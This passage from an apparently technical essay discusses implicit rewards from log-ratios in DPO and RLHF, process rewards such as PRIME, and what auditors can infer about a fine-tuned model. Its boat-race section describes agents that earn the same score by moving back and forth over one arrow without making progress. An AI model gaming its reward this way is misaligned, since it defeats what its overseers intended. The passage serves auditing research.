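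The same experiments weaken a rival explanation, that an implicit reward model has to learn to write good responses in order to recognise them. Razin and colleagues prove that a policy's implicit reward can separate correct from incorrect responses by a margin $\delta$ while the probability of a correct response rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so correct responses that start out rare enough stay rare. The proof constructs a suitable distribution but does not show that a language model can represent it, which is doubtful for hard problems. In practice, though, they found the same effect when they trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. The model's implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model, yet the model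 could not generate any correct cycles. This result concerns ranking accuracy, so the difficulty of writing good responses could still explain why policies trained with DPO often do worse than those trained with RLHF.

### Process rewards from log-ratios

Implicit rewards have been more successful at judging partial solutions. A process reward scores each step of a solution, which normally requires a label for every step. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by training a language model as a scorer on complete solutions, with the log-ratio as its reward. The log-ratio summed up to any token is the value function $V$ of the scorer's own reward, apart from a constant that depends on the prompt. This follows from the definition of the log-ratio, so it holds for any training loss.

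They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight solutions to each of 33,000 mathematics problems, then used it to choose among 64 new solutions per problem. The original model's solutions were correct 44.6% of the time, and the chosen ones 57.0%. A method that labels each step by sampling many continuations reached 52.8% and used at least 40 times as much computation. Choosing by the original model's log-probabilities already gave 52.2%, so part of the gain did not come from the reward training.

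When Yuan and colleagues had the best scorer answer questions directly, its accuracy was 25.8%, down from 45.2% before training. The only scorer that answered more accurately after training was the worst at choosing solutions. Likelihood displacement could explain how a model becomes good at scoring but worse at answering, since training can widen the likelihood gap between correct and incorrect solutions while moving probability to other texts.

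Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, use these scores in reinforcement learning. Their method, PRIME, trains a policy and a separate scorer together. The policy receives each token's log-ratio from the scorer in addition to the usual reward for a correct final answer. After every batch, PRIME updates the scorer using the policy's latest solutions and whether they were correct. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and coding benchmarks after 240 steps of PRIME, compared with 36.9% when trained on final answers alone. PRIME also reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps.

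In theory, the gain should come from faster learning rather than a different goal. If the scorer gave every correct solution to a problem the same total reward and every incorrect solution a lower total, the added rewards would not change which policies are best, only how early the policy learns which tokens helped.

Updating the scorer during training was essential. Cui and colleagues also tried a scorer trained beforehand on 500,000 extra solutions and then frozen. Its accuracy started high but declined as the policy moved away from the data the scorer had seen. An updated scorer that started as a copy of the supervised model, and so gave every token zero reward at first, improved throughout and gave better results. The log-ratio was a useful reward near its current training data, which fits the finding about wording. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*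 (2026) also reports that token-level implicit rewards fit their training data well but often generalise poorly. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents that act over many steps. It computes a log-ratio for each action and uses the previous policy as the reference.

### One reward, many policies

Inferring a policy from a reward is also ambiguous. A policy at a KL divergence of $\varepsilon$ from the unrestricted optimum loses $\beta\varepsilon$ on the RLHF objective. With $\beta = 0.04$, a loss of 0.01 allows a divergence of 0.25. If the optimum splits evenly between two responses, a policy within that limit can give one of them about 84% of the probability.

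Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the Solution Space of Neural Networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, search for such policies systematically. Their method starts from a trained network and uses the Hessian of a loss to find small parameter changes that barely affect a chosen quantity. The loss measures how far that quantity has drifted. The method takes a step in those directions, corrects the remaining drift by gradient descent, and recomputes the directions when they are no longer accurate. These null directions are changes to the parameters, unlike the reward changes that earlier sections call null. For reinforcement learning, they keep an estimate of the return fixed and steer towards policies whose actions differ as much as possible from those of the original policy.

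One test was a boat race on a small grid. The agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction and loses 1 point per step. Circling the track enters four arrows in eight steps, while stepping on and off a single arrow enters one every two steps, so both strategies earn half a point per step. Huang and colleagues trained ten agents on true clockwise progress, and all ten circled the track. They then ran ten searches for different behaviour that earned the same points, and three ended at an agent that moved back and forth over one arrow and made no progress.

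Such differences can also help. In another task, an agent had to find the source of an odour carried by wind. The original agent swept back and forth across the wind, while an alternative with a similar return followed the edge of the plume. When the wind changed direction midway, the alternative succeeded more than twice as often as the original. When the odour was sparse, only the alternative ever succeeded.

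The agents were small, with about 15,700 parameters in the boat race, and Huang and colleagues did not apply the method to language models. But the boat race shows that an auditor cannot infer how a model behaves from its reward function and score alone. Log-ratios would distinguish the two kinds of agent because they compare the policies' actions directly.

### What an auditor can infer

Log-ratios are thus better evidence about a policy than about its training reward. They show exactly which responses fine-tuning made more or less probable, including responses that the auditor writes and the model would rarely give. A large positive log-ratio for a harmful response means that training made it more likely, but does not prove that the reward favoured it. Shared parameters can raise the probability of a response that the reward penalises, as in the earlier example where replies to greetings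 became longer. An auditor should also test several wordings of a response, since their log-ratios may differ in sign.

A log-ratio near zero is no evidence that a property had no effect on the reward. In an earlier example, a reward for accuracy did not change a policy that could adjust only length. The auditor also needs to know beta to recover the size of the reward. Cui and colleagues trained with no KL penalty, and in such runs the log-ratios depend heavily on when training stopped.

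An auditor can test a proposed training reward $r$. If training reached an optimum with a known beta, the gap between $r$ and the implicit reward must be uncorrelated with the score functions at the trained policy. In the three-response example, the gap for the reward $(1,2,0)$ has a covariance of −0.45 with the score function, so this reward cannot have produced the policy. A real model could also fail the test because training stopped early, which is common. Passing the test does not confirm the reward, since $(1.39,0,0.69)$ and $(2.40,0,3.40)$ both pass.

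A second model trained on the same reward can distinguish candidate rewards that the first cannot. With logits $(\theta,0,0)$ and the same base and beta, the optimum is $\theta=1.04$ for the first of these rewards and $\theta=0.70$ for the second. The two policies together determine the reward of all three responses up to a constant. Language models have far more null directions, so even many models with different architectures would only narrow the set of possible rewards.
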